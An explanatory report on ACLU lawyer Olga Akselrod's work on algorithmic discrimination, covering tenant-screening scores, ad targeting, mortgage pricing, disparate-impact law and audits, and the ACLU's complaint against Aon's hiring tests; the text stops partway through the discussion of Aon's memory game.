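# Olga Akselrod of the ACLU on algorithmic discrimination and AI civil rights

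## Who is Olga Akselrod, and why does she think AI can deepen inequality?

Olga Akselrod is a senior counsel in the Racial Justice Program of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil liberties organisation. She leads its work on algorithmic discrimination in employment and other economic opportunities. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably gives a legally protected group worse treatment or worse outcomes. Automated systems now help decide who sees a job advertisement, who gets an apartment and what a borrower pays for a mortgage. Akselrod has written about these systems since 2021, both alone and with colleagues, and the ACLU has made many of the same points in filings without a named author.

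Akselrod studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and holds a master's degree in political science from Johns Hopkins and a law degree from New York University. Through a fellowship, she worked as an associate at the law firm Fried Frank and then as assistant counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation. She spent the next 13 years at the Innocence Project, which works to exonerate wrongly convicted people, and became its director of intake and evaluation. She joined the ACLU in December 2019 and has also worked there against discriminatory policing and unjust legal fines and fees, according to the ACLU's profile, *Olga Akselrod*.

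### The legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. For example, an employer may reject an applicant for a driving job because she has no licence, but not because she is a woman.

A proxy is data that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, a ZIP code (the US postal code) is a good clue to a resident's race. The Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021) explains that if lenders have discriminated against a neighbourhood, an algorithm trained on their data can pick up the pattern and charge people in that ZIP code more for loans, without ever receiving anyone's race.

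Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord rejects a tenant because she is Black. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice. If the practice is not justified, it is unlawful even without proof of intent. Suppose a landlord refuses everyone who has ever faced an eviction case. The rule applies to everyone, but if landlords bring such cases against Black women far more often than against others, it excludes Black women disproportionately. Disparate impact matters for algorithms because a model can produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

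### The 2021 essay

Akselrod (2021) set out her general argument in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Deepen Racial and Economic Inequities* on 13 July, the day the ACLU and its partners called on the Biden administration to put civil rights at the centre of its AI policy. She starts with the economic case for AI, that it promises productivity, growth and jobs, and asks who would benefit. People build AI and deploy it in institutions with a long record of discrimination, including courts, workplaces and banks. She identifies several points at which that discrimination enters AI systems.

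One is the outcome that the system has to predict. The essay gives no example here, but the ACLU gave one two years later in *Tenant Protections for Enterprise-Backed Multifamily Properties Request For Input* (2023), a comment to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises government-sponsored companies that back rental housing. The comment repeats two of Akselrod's sentences almost word for word, though it lists three of her colleagues as contacts and not her. A landlord wants to know whether an applicant will endanger the neighbours. No dataset records that, so developers often have the model predict arrest instead. Police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, so a model could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about safety. More data would not fix this error, because it comes from the choice of what to predict.

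Bias can also come from training data, the past examples a model learns from. Akselrod calls this data "often discriminatory or unrepresentative" for people of colour, women and other marginalised groups. The ACLU comment gives the example of a developer who trains a model on profiles of "successful tenants", all of them men in one income bracket. The model learns to favour the traits those men share, and it may give a lower score to a good tenant who lacks them.

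Akselrod adds that bias can arise anywhere in a system's design, development, implementation and use. This is the least specific part of her argument, though the tenant-screening cases below make it somewhat more concrete. She also says that the technology industry has too few people who understand these harms and could work to address them, which makes the other problems worse, but the essay gives no figures on this shortage.

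All of this explains how an automated system can reproduce existing discrimination. Akselrod goes further and concludes, "Rather than help eliminate discriminatory practices, AI has worsened them." Showing that AI has made discrimination worse requires comparing it with landlords, loan officers and advertisers who made the same decisions before the software or still make them without it. The evidence on how they compare differs between housing, advertising and credit.

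### Tenant screening

Akselrod herself discusses tenant screening in two short paragraphs of the 2021 essay. She writes that the algorithms draw on eviction and criminal histories, which reflect old racial disparities and are "notoriously full of errors", and that people who can afford the rent lose homes as a result. The detail comes from the ACLU and other organisations.

Tenant screening companies sell landlords a report on each applicant. They collect credit scores, court records and housing history from credit agencies, data brokers and people-search databases, and try to match these records to the right person. Often they then run the file through a proprietary model that produces a risk score or a recommendation. In some cases the landlord receives only the score or recommendation, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Comments on Tenant Screening Request for Information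 by FTC and CFPB*.

Mistakes occur when a name search matches an applicant to a stranger's criminal record, or when a database keeps a record that a court has sealed or leaves out how a case ended. Upturn's *Comments to the FHFA on Tenant Protections for Enterprise-Backed Multifamily* puts the share of eviction records with ambiguous information about the case at 22% or more. A person reading the file might notice a mistake, but the landlord can't see it once the model has turned the file into a single number, and applicants rarely see their scores. In July 2023 a federal court in Connecticut held one screening company liable for willfully failing to make it possible to request a consumer report, a ruling the ACLU cites as an example of how little applicants can find out.

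Disparities carry over into scores even when every record is correct. An eviction record usually begins when a landlord files a case, whatever the outcome. The ACLU describes a tenant, N. Smith, whose landlord filed against her in 2012. They reached an agreement and she never lost her home, but three years later a property company refused her another apartment because it rejected anyone with an eviction record. The ACLU and its partners sued, and the case settled in her favour. In King County, Washington, landlords were nearly four times as likely to file against Black tenants as against white ones, and more than five times as likely to file against households headed by Black women as against their white counterparts. ACLU analysts examined national data from 2012 to 2016 and found that in 17 of 36 states, landlords filed against Black women at no less than twice the rate for white renters,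 and that cases against Black women were more likely to be dismissed. A score that counts filings therefore disadvantages Black women most, even though many of those filings did not lead to an eviction.

The screening industry answers that the records are useful. In February 2023, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked the public how criminal records, eviction records and algorithms affect rental decisions. The ACLU filed a comment that May, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association's list of submissions. The association's own *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) says credit and eviction information gives insight into whether consumers will be "able and willing to satisfy their lease obligations".

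That is plausible for a recent court judgment over unpaid rent and much less so for a case like Smith's. The ACLU slightly overstates its case on criminal records. It tells the housing agency that criminal history "is not a predictor of housing success" and cites a study of more than 10,500 households. The study found that at least 11 of 15 categories of offence had no negative effect on how a tenancy ended, and that the effect of a past offence faded with time. This is a good argument against blanket bans, but up to four categories may still predict how a tenancy ends.

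The ACLU has a reason to think automation has made tenant screening worse. An applicant can explain a dismissed case to a landlord, but she has no such chance with a score she never sees. However, landlords may not be much fairer. The ACLU cites research in which landlords who read screening reports judged applicants harshly for any eviction record, whether it was a judgment or only a filing. Neither point shows whether using scores leads to more rejections of Black applicants than landlords' own decisions would.

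Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers, sued in Massachusetts over one such score. They said landlords had rejected them because of their SafeRent Score, a number from the screening company SafeRent Solutions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, they brought a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. Their complaint was largely about how the algorithm was designed. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein say a public housing authority pays on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, but the algorithm ignored this, and landlords could not adjust the score to compensate.

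SafeRent replied that it only scored applicants and left the decision to the landlord. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, the plaintiffs and the Justice Department argued that the score still played a role in access to housing, and the judge let those claims go ahead. The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the deal on 20 November 2024. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts certifies the classes of renters "for purposes of settlement only", so no court ruled on whether the score discriminated.

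The change in practice probably matters more than the money. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score, or a recommendation to accept or decline based on one, in its reports on voucher holders. A landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant has no publicly funded voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). SafeRent can therefore still score other renters. Akselrod does not appear to have commented publicly on the case, and the lawyers the court appointed for the renters came from other organisations.

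### Online advertising

People can't apply for an apartment or a job if they don't know it exists. In January 2022, Linda Morris, a lawyer in the ACLU's Women's Rights Project, and Akselrod published *Holding Facebook Accountable for Digital Redlining*. Redlining was the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Morris and Akselrod use "digital redlining" to mean using technology to perpetuate discrimination, in this case through advertisements that reach some groups and miss others.

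They describe two stages. The advertiser first chooses the kinds of people who should see the advertisement, and may do so by ZIP code, which they call "a clear proxy for race in our still-segregated country". Facebook's delivery algorithm then predicts which people in that audience to show it to, based on where they live, what they like and which groups they join. Either stage can exclude people, and they have no way to notice.

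The ACLU had already fought over the first stage. In 2018 it filed charges against Facebook with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. It acted on behalf of three women, a union and a large class of users who had missed job advertisements because of gender-based targeting. Facebook agreed in 2019 to withdraw the most explicit tools, but Morris and Akselrod argue that its remaining tools could discriminate just as effectively. Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* describes one of these, "Special Ad Audiences". An advertiser uploaded a list of people, and Facebook found others who behaved similarly online, without using age, gender or ZIP code. Discrimination is still hard to prevent because online behaviour is correlated with race and sex. If the original list is mostly white,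 the new audience may well be mostly white too.

For the second stage, they cite an audit of Facebook's ad delivery system. Facebook showed ads for car sales jobs to more men than women, and ads for jewellery sales jobs to more women than men. Both are sales jobs, so different qualifications are unlikely to explain the gap. The audit is good evidence that delivery can sort people by sex, but it does not test race or housing.

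Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Morris and Akselrod say it should not protect Facebook here, because designing and selling the targeting tools and running the delivery algorithm are Facebook's own conduct. The ACLU made this argument in two lawsuits by people who had missed housing advertisements. The ACLU's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* summarises one of them, in which the ACLU joined three other groups in a brief to a federal appeals court.

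Five months after the essay, Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to remove features that had let landlords, employers and lenders discriminate, and to overhaul its advertising algorithm. It is hard to say how much the ACLU's work contributed to the settlement, since the government brought its own case. Free Press, one of the groups behind the Vargas brief, celebrates a later ruling against Facebook in *Why a Recent Court Decision Is a Huge Win for Digital Civil Rights*.

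The joint essay makes a more careful claim than the 2021 essay about whether AI worsens inequality. It calls online discrimination "just as harmful" as offline discrimination, rather than more harmful.

### Mortgage lending

Credit is the area where algorithms have been compared with human decision-makers, and the comparison counts against Akselrod's argument. In her 2021 essay, she writes that people of colour seeking home loans "have been overcharged by millions thanks to AI tools used by lenders". She does not name a study there. The most likely source is Berkeley research that was widely covered in the press, including under the headline *Disparity in home lending costs minorities millions, researchers find*. The academic paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, was cited by the ACLU in its 2023 comment on housing. If that is right,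 the overcharging figure comes from the same research as the best-known comparison of algorithmic and face-to-face lenders.

The researchers compared what Black, Latino and white borrowers paid on nearly 7 million 30-year mortgages, both in person and online. In person, Black and Latino borrowers paid on average almost 0.08 of a percentage point more in interest than white borrowers, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 balance. They also paid higher refinancing fees. Mortgage Professional America's *Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds* gives a range of 0.056 to 0.086 points for purchase loans and 0.03 for refinancing, and puts the total cost to borrowers at $250 million to $500 million a year.

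Borrowers who applied online or through an app also paid more if they were Black or Latino, but their terms were slightly better than in person.

Akselrod is right that software meant to take prejudice out of lending failed to eliminate the problem, since the study found that Black and Latino borrowers were still charged more. But the study does not show that software made the problem worse, and the smaller gap among online loans suggests the opposite. Her sentence also attributes too much of the cost to AI, because the hundreds of millions of dollars include loans that people arranged face to face. Still, borrowers choose how to apply, and those who apply online may differ from those who visit a branch, so the smaller gap online does not prove that software made lending fairer.

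In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. In 2021, the news site The Markup tried to separate the effect of race from that of finances by examining 2019 lending decisions on 2 million conventional mortgage applications. Its investigation, which CBS News covered, found that lenders were on average 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The Mortgage Bankers Association disputed the suggestion that its industry perpetuates discrimination, according to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*. The analysis left out FICO credit scores, which lenders rely on and which are not public, so some of the gap may reflect differences in credit history. Those histories are unequal partly because people of colour have had less access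 to banks, a point Akselrod also makes about training data. The 80% figure also combines decisions by software and by loan officers, so we can't tell from it which of them treated Black applicants worse.

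## How can discrimination by an algorithm be detected and proved?

Outcome data can show that Black borrowers pay more for loans, but to win a discrimination case, a person must also connect that gap to something the law forbids. Disparate treatment requires intent, which is hard to show when a model has learned a proxy that nobody chose. Rejected applicants rarely see the data or the code. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer and former adviser to President Biden, adds that some models are opaque even to the people who built them. His January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups, defends disparate impact as the answer to this problem.

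One of his examples is Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through a screening platform run by the software company Workday, and every employer rejected him, once within an hour. He sued Workday. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because there were too few signs of intent, but let his disparate impact claims proceed. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, but the ruling gave Mobley the chance to prove it and to demand information from the company. Plaintiffs who get that far sometimes find evidence that a model uses race directly, which would support a claim of intentional discrimination.

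### The disparate-impact test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but the lowest jobs at a North Carolina plant. Black applicants, whom the state's schools had long discriminated against, met these requirements much less often than white applicants, and neither requirement was related to how well people did the work. The Court ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

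In 1989 the Court made these cases harder to win by leaving plaintiffs with the burden of proving that a practice was unjustified. Congress moved the burden of proving justification to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also added disparate impact to the text of Title VII. A case now has up to three stages.

The applicant starts by identifying a particular practice and showing that it causes a disparity. The right comparison is with qualified people available for the job, rather than the whole population. The gap must also be statistically significant, which usually means chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

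The employer can then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In May 2023 the EEOC published *Select Issues*, guidance on hiring algorithms that it later took off its website. The guidance explained that a test has to measure skills for the particular job rather than ability in general. An employer may easily defend a typing test for court reporters but be unable to defend one for warehouse workers.

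If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt. This may be easier with software than it was with paper tests. Developers can often build several equally accurate models that select different people, as Bains points out, so a fairer one may well exist.

The hard question is how much accuracy a company has to give up to reduce disparities. It arose in lending, where the law uses a similar test. Upstart, a company that uses AI to decide on student loans, let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants less often and proposed changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart refused because the changed model would be worse at predicting who would default or repay early. Relman Colfax thought the loss of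 accuracy was too small to matter in practice and believed a court would agree.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual quick check for a disparity is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The ratio depends heavily on where the employer sets the pass mark.

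Suppose two groups take a hiring test. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the employer sets the pass mark at the higher group's average, 50% of that group passes. About 31% of the lower-scoring group passes, because the mark is half a standard deviation above that group's average. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.31 divided by 0.50, or 0.62, which fails the rule.

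If the employer lowers the pass mark until 90% of the higher group passes, the mark is 1.28 standard deviations below that group's average and 0.78 below the other's, so about 78% of the lower group passes. The ratio of the pass rates rises to 0.87, and the test no longer fails.

| Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 | Not below 0.8 |
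| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | Below 0.8 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | Below 0.8 |

The test and the gap between the groups are the same in every row. Even with the lowest pass mark, the employer rejects 22% of the lower group and 10% of the higher one. People in the lower group are more than twice as likely to be rejected, but the rule does not flag this disparity.

Sample size matters too. If five of ten applicants from one group pass and three of ten from another, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce pass rates of 90% and 78%, so an applicant could still bring a case even though the ratio is above 0.8. The EEOC guidance accordingly called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Passing or failing the rule also doesn't establish whether a test is useful.

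Akselrod welcomed the guidance in a statement the ACLU (2023) issued the same day, calling it "a good step forward." She said employers should use only tools that have been "robustly tested" and that measure job-relevant characteristics. She also wanted applicants to receive notice and a way to appeal. Those two demands go beyond the disparate-impact test, which concerns whether a practice is justified, not whether people know about it.

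### Algorithm audits

In November 2023, Marissa Gerchick, a data scientist at the ACLU, and Akselrod published *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing is Key to Protecting Civil Rights in the Digital Age*. They argue that employers should avoid some tools altogether, including personality assessments and interviews analysed by AI, because the risk of discrimination is too high, and should commission audits of other tools before adopting them and periodically afterwards.

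They say an audit should measure how the system performs when it works and when it fails. It should break the results down by race, sex, age, disability and combinations of these, using data that reflect how employers actually use the tool. The auditor should be independent of whoever built or deployed the tool. They warn that a company can otherwise game the audit and use it to make a discriminatory system look legitimate.

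Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit every year and publish the results by race and sex. The law doesn't require results by disability or age. It also doesn't limit how large a disparity may be, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the software replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that the law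 doesn't cover its tool, or doesn't use such a tool.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, who thank Akselrod for feedback, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, which they analyze in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier student survey, which found almost every ratio above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low. A low ratio for one small group may also be due to chance.

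Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose an audit lists 100 Black applicants, 50 of whom advance, and another 50 people of unknown race. If the people of unknown race were all Black and none advanced, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 150, or 33%. If they all advanced instead, it would be 67%. If the most successful group had a 50% rate, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33.

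Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the more realistic assumption that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many of the reassuring results in doubt.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and Akselrod object that this can hide discrimination. For example, one employer might have 450 male and 450 female applicants and advance half of each group. Another might have 50 of each and advance 25 men but only 5 women, a ratio of 0.2. In the pooled data, 50% of the men and 46% of the women advance, so the ratio is 0.92, which looks harmless. The second employer could publish that figure as its own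 audit.

For tools that produce scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, but employers may not use the median as their pass mark. If the two groups in the hypothetical test were the same size, about 60% of one and 40% of the other would score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. If an employer set a pass mark that only a tenth of the higher-scoring group reached, the ratio would be 0.37, but the audit would still report 0.67.

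Some of the audits reflected real hiring even less, because auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator.

*Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that New York City's Local Law 144 had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the State Comptroller has since reviewed how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and the city agency in charge has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI conducts many of the audits the law requires.

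### Independent testing

Audits depend on what employers and vendors choose to reveal. In *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, Gerchick and Akselrod (2024) call on academic researchers to test hiring tools from the outside. Researchers have studied large platforms such as Facebook and LinkedIn, but have done very little work on the hundreds of smaller products employers use to evaluate applicants. Gerchick and Akselrod think published findings would help regulators and lawyers identify cases, and might lead employers to stop buying tools shown to be harmful.

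One method they suggest is matched-pair testing, which civil rights groups have long used against landlords and employers. It compares two applicants, real or invented, who are alike in every relevant way except for one protected characteristic. A researcher could repeatedly submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, one more common among Black Americans and the other more common among white Americans. If the tool consistently ranks the CVs with one group's names lower, qualifications can't be the reason.

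This would be good evidence that a tool responds to race or to a proxy such as a name. It would not detect the disparity in the hypothetical test above, where two people with the same answers always get the same score but the groups tend to answer differently. Detecting that disparity requires results for a large number of real applicants, which belong to the employer or the vendor.

Gerchick and Akselrod recognise that secrecy is the main obstacle. Applicants usually don't know that a tool has assessed them, and vendors seldom disclose their data or design choices. As a result, the companies that sell and use the tools often shape the research on them. As a small remedy, the ACLU published short technical summaries of three tests sold by Aon, the vendor it has filed complaints against.

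### The federal retreat

Government agencies can demand records that researchers and applicants can't get, but they have largely stopped doing so in disparate impact cases. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give these cases low priority and to begin repealing the rules behind them.

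An internal EEOC memo set out a plan to close all pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025 and let the workers sue on their own, according to *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*. In December the Justice Department, without first asking for public comment, repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The repeal matters because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under those rules, so only the government could enforce them.

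The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules on equal access to loans. The federal housing department took down its 2024 guidance on tenant screening, but the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015.

Akselrod does not appear to have commented publicly on the order or on the changes that followed. Three of her ACLU colleagues, Hinger, Mimbela and Morris (2025), defended the doctrine that October. They argue that it matters more now because companies hold detailed data on what people buy and how they live, which makes it easier to treat groups differently without mentioning race.

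### The constitutional dispute

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) makes the fullest case against disparate impact. The opinion, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent to the head of the EEOC on 9 June, concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional.

The main argument is that an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its hiring until the numbers match, because almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. The Constitution forbids the government from discriminating by race, and on this view the government may not pressure employers into doing it either. The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme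 Court held that doing so was intentional discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful.

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intent. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the work. The applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative was just as effective, and would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. Under that standard, Upstart could probably have rejected its monitor's proposals easily. An algorithm that had picked up a proxy by accident would usually withstand a challenge too, because nobody intended it to use the proxy.

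*Griggs* doesn't fit this reading easily, because the workers won even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The opinion responds that there was at least a serious risk that the company had intended to discriminate, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect.

Bains wrote his defence five months earlier, in response to the executive order. He thanks Akselrod and five others for comments but takes sole responsibility for the content, so his arguments are not necessarily hers. He replies that a difference in outcomes alone never establishes liability. The gap has to be significant, the employer can justify the practice, and Title VII itself says it does not require quotas. He notes that the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact in housing in 2015 after hearing arguments that it was unconstitutional.

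He is right about what the test requires, but that does not fully answer the point about incentives. Employers choose their tests before any court has judged them, and changing the numbers can be cheaper than proving a test valid. In the worked example, lowering the pass mark raises the ratio above 0.8 without making the test more relevant to the job.

The two sides disagree about whether that would be wrong. The lower mark applies to everyone, and Bains considers it lawful to pursue equal opportunity by means that don't classify anyone by race. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Bains's report predates that decision.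 The case concerns voting rather than employment, so the courts still have to decide whether its reasoning applies to Title VII.

Until they do, the opinion does not change the statute, and workers can still sue, as Zheliabovskii explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that four states have recently written disparate impact into their own laws or strengthened it. Checking a hiring tool for disparities protects employers against such suits, but federal officials now object to decisions based on the results. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes companies weighing whether to keep testing at all.

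Evidence may also become scarcer. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, in 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree. The agency has voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers list their workers by race and sex. Both changes were still proposals when Ogletree and another law firm, Seyfarth, described them.

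## What does she object to in automated hiring tests, and what have the complaints achieved?

In August 2023 Akselrod and Cody Venzke, a policy lawyer at the ACLU, published *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired*. They describe automated tools at almost every stage of hiring. Employers use them to target job advertisements, find candidates on sites such as LinkedIn and rank CVs by keyword. Applicants who get further may have to take a personality quiz, play a short video game or record an interview that no person watches. Akselrod and Venzke cite reports that 70% of companies use automated tools in hiring.

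Many of these tools look for patterns in an employer's past hiring, but those patterns may be unrelated to the work. One CV screening tool linked success as an employee to being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Both could be proxies, since the name is a strong clue to an applicant's sex and the sport is probably a clue to race and class. Akselrod and Venzke don't say whether an employer ever hired people with this tool, so the example shows how the error arises but not how common it is.

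They also object to scoring personality traits such as positivity and extroversion. These traits are often unnecessary for the job, and testing for them can screen out people with autism, depression or attention deficit disorder. They are "extremely skeptical" that software can judge personality from tone of voice, facial expression or mouse-click speed.

Applicants can rarely contest any of this. Disabled applicants have a legal right to ask for an accommodation, such as a different kind of test, but they can't tell whether they need one if they don't know what the test measures. If they don't know that software scored them, they have little reason to suspect discrimination.

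In May 2024 Akselrod wrote another essay with Ricardo Mimbela, a communications strategist at the ACLU. They argue that automated tools are the latest in a long line of employment tests that have harmed job seekers, citing Duke Power's tests in *Griggs* as an early example. On this view, a personality test with irrelevant questions would be unfair even if given on paper, and automation adds to the problem. They think people have paid much less attention to how such tests affect disabled applicants than to racial discrimination.

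### The complaint against Aon

On 30 May 2024 the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Aon Consulting, which says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. Akselrod was the first of five ACLU lawyers to sign the *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*. They allege that three of Aon's products are likely to discriminate, and that Aon deceives employers and applicants by advertising its assessments as "bias-free" and with "no adverse impact" (adverse impact is another term for disparate impact).

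The FTC enforces consumer protection law, which applies directly to what a vendor tells its customers. The ACLU therefore has to show that Aon's claims are likely to mislead reasonable buyers or applicants about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that a particular employer rejected someone unlawfully.

### The personality test

ADEPT-15, short for Adaptive Employee Personality Test, scores people on 15 traits, including "Liveliness", "Composure" and "Awareness". Applicants see two statements at a time. Aon generally pairs statements that sound equally flattering, to make it harder to fake a good answer. The applicant must choose one and mark how strongly she agrees with it. An algorithm uses her answers to estimate her traits and picks the next pair from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. The employer can receive a score for each trait or an overall score for how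 well she fits the job.

The ACLU compared some of the statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use when they assess people for autism.

| ADEPT-15 | Autism questionnaire |
|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." | "It can be very hard to read someone's face, hand and body movements…" |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people." | "I enjoy social occasions." |
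| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable." | "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again." |

Some of the ADEPT-15 wording comes from the memory of the ACLU's client, an autistic man who took the test, so it may not be exact. But the traits the test measures also overlap with the signs clinicians use to diagnose autism. Aon's "Flexibility" measures adaptability, for example, and one of those signs is insistence on routine. Ten of the 15 traits come from a standard model of personality, and a 2019 meta-analysis found that autism was associated with higher neuroticism and lower scores on the model's other four scales.

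The ACLU infers from this that autistic people get more extreme scores on ADEPT-15 and lose jobs as a result. It has no ADEPT-15 results for autistic applicants. Its inference about scores is reasonable because the traits are so close to the ones in the research, but the effect on jobs is less certain because employers can choose which traits to count.

Two of the supporting arguments are weaker. The ACLU says Aon flags people with extreme scores as potential problems, but the passages it quotes from Aon's guide only advise employers to consider extreme scores carefully and warn that people under stress can overuse certain behaviours. The ACLU also argues that the algorithm may push autistic applicants towards the extremes by showing them more extreme statements. But adaptive tests choose questions near a person's estimated level to measure it more precisely, which should not in itself make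 the score more extreme.

The evidence about Aon's precautions is stronger. Aon advertised ADEPT-15 as "developed from the ground up" to keep differences between groups small, including differences by disability. The ACLU found only one step that dealt with disability in 166 pages of technical documentation, which was a review of the test's statements by outside lawyers. Aon's examples were words such as "seeing" and "hearing", which concern physical disabilities. The ACLU found no sign that Aon had asked autistic people or experts on autism to check the test.

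The documentation also gives reason to doubt that the scores are consistent. Aon gave the test to the same people twice, two weeks apart, and compared the results. A perfectly consistent test would have a reliability of 1, and Aon advises employers not to buy a test below 0.7. Ten of the 15 traits fell below 0.7, and "Awareness", the trait closest to the autism questionnaires, had the lowest reliability, at 0.44.

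### The video interview

With vidAssess-AI, applicants record spoken answers to set questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a language model marks words and phrases as positive or negative signs of ADEPT-15 traits. Aon says it doesn't score applicants' appearance because the technology for that is not advanced enough.

Any problem with the ADEPT-15 traits also affects vidAssess-AI, and the transcription could add another. A developer of vidAssess-AI wrote that it used an IBM speech recognition service. In 2020, independent researchers found that an IBM system made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. If the software transcribes an answer incorrectly, the model scores words the applicant never said. The ACLU acknowledges that it doesn't know whether Aon used the version the researchers tested. Aon has not published any results for vidAssess-AI by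 race or disability, so the case against the tool is based on what is known about its parts.

### The memory game

gridChallenge tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. The applicant watches circles or arrows light up on the screen, judges whether a pattern is symmetrical, and then has to recall where the shapes were and in what order. There are nine rounds.

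For this test, the ACLU has scores that Aon itself published. Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers. The gap was 0.38 for people of two or more ethnicities, 0.37 for Hispanic or Latino people and 0.35 for Asian people.

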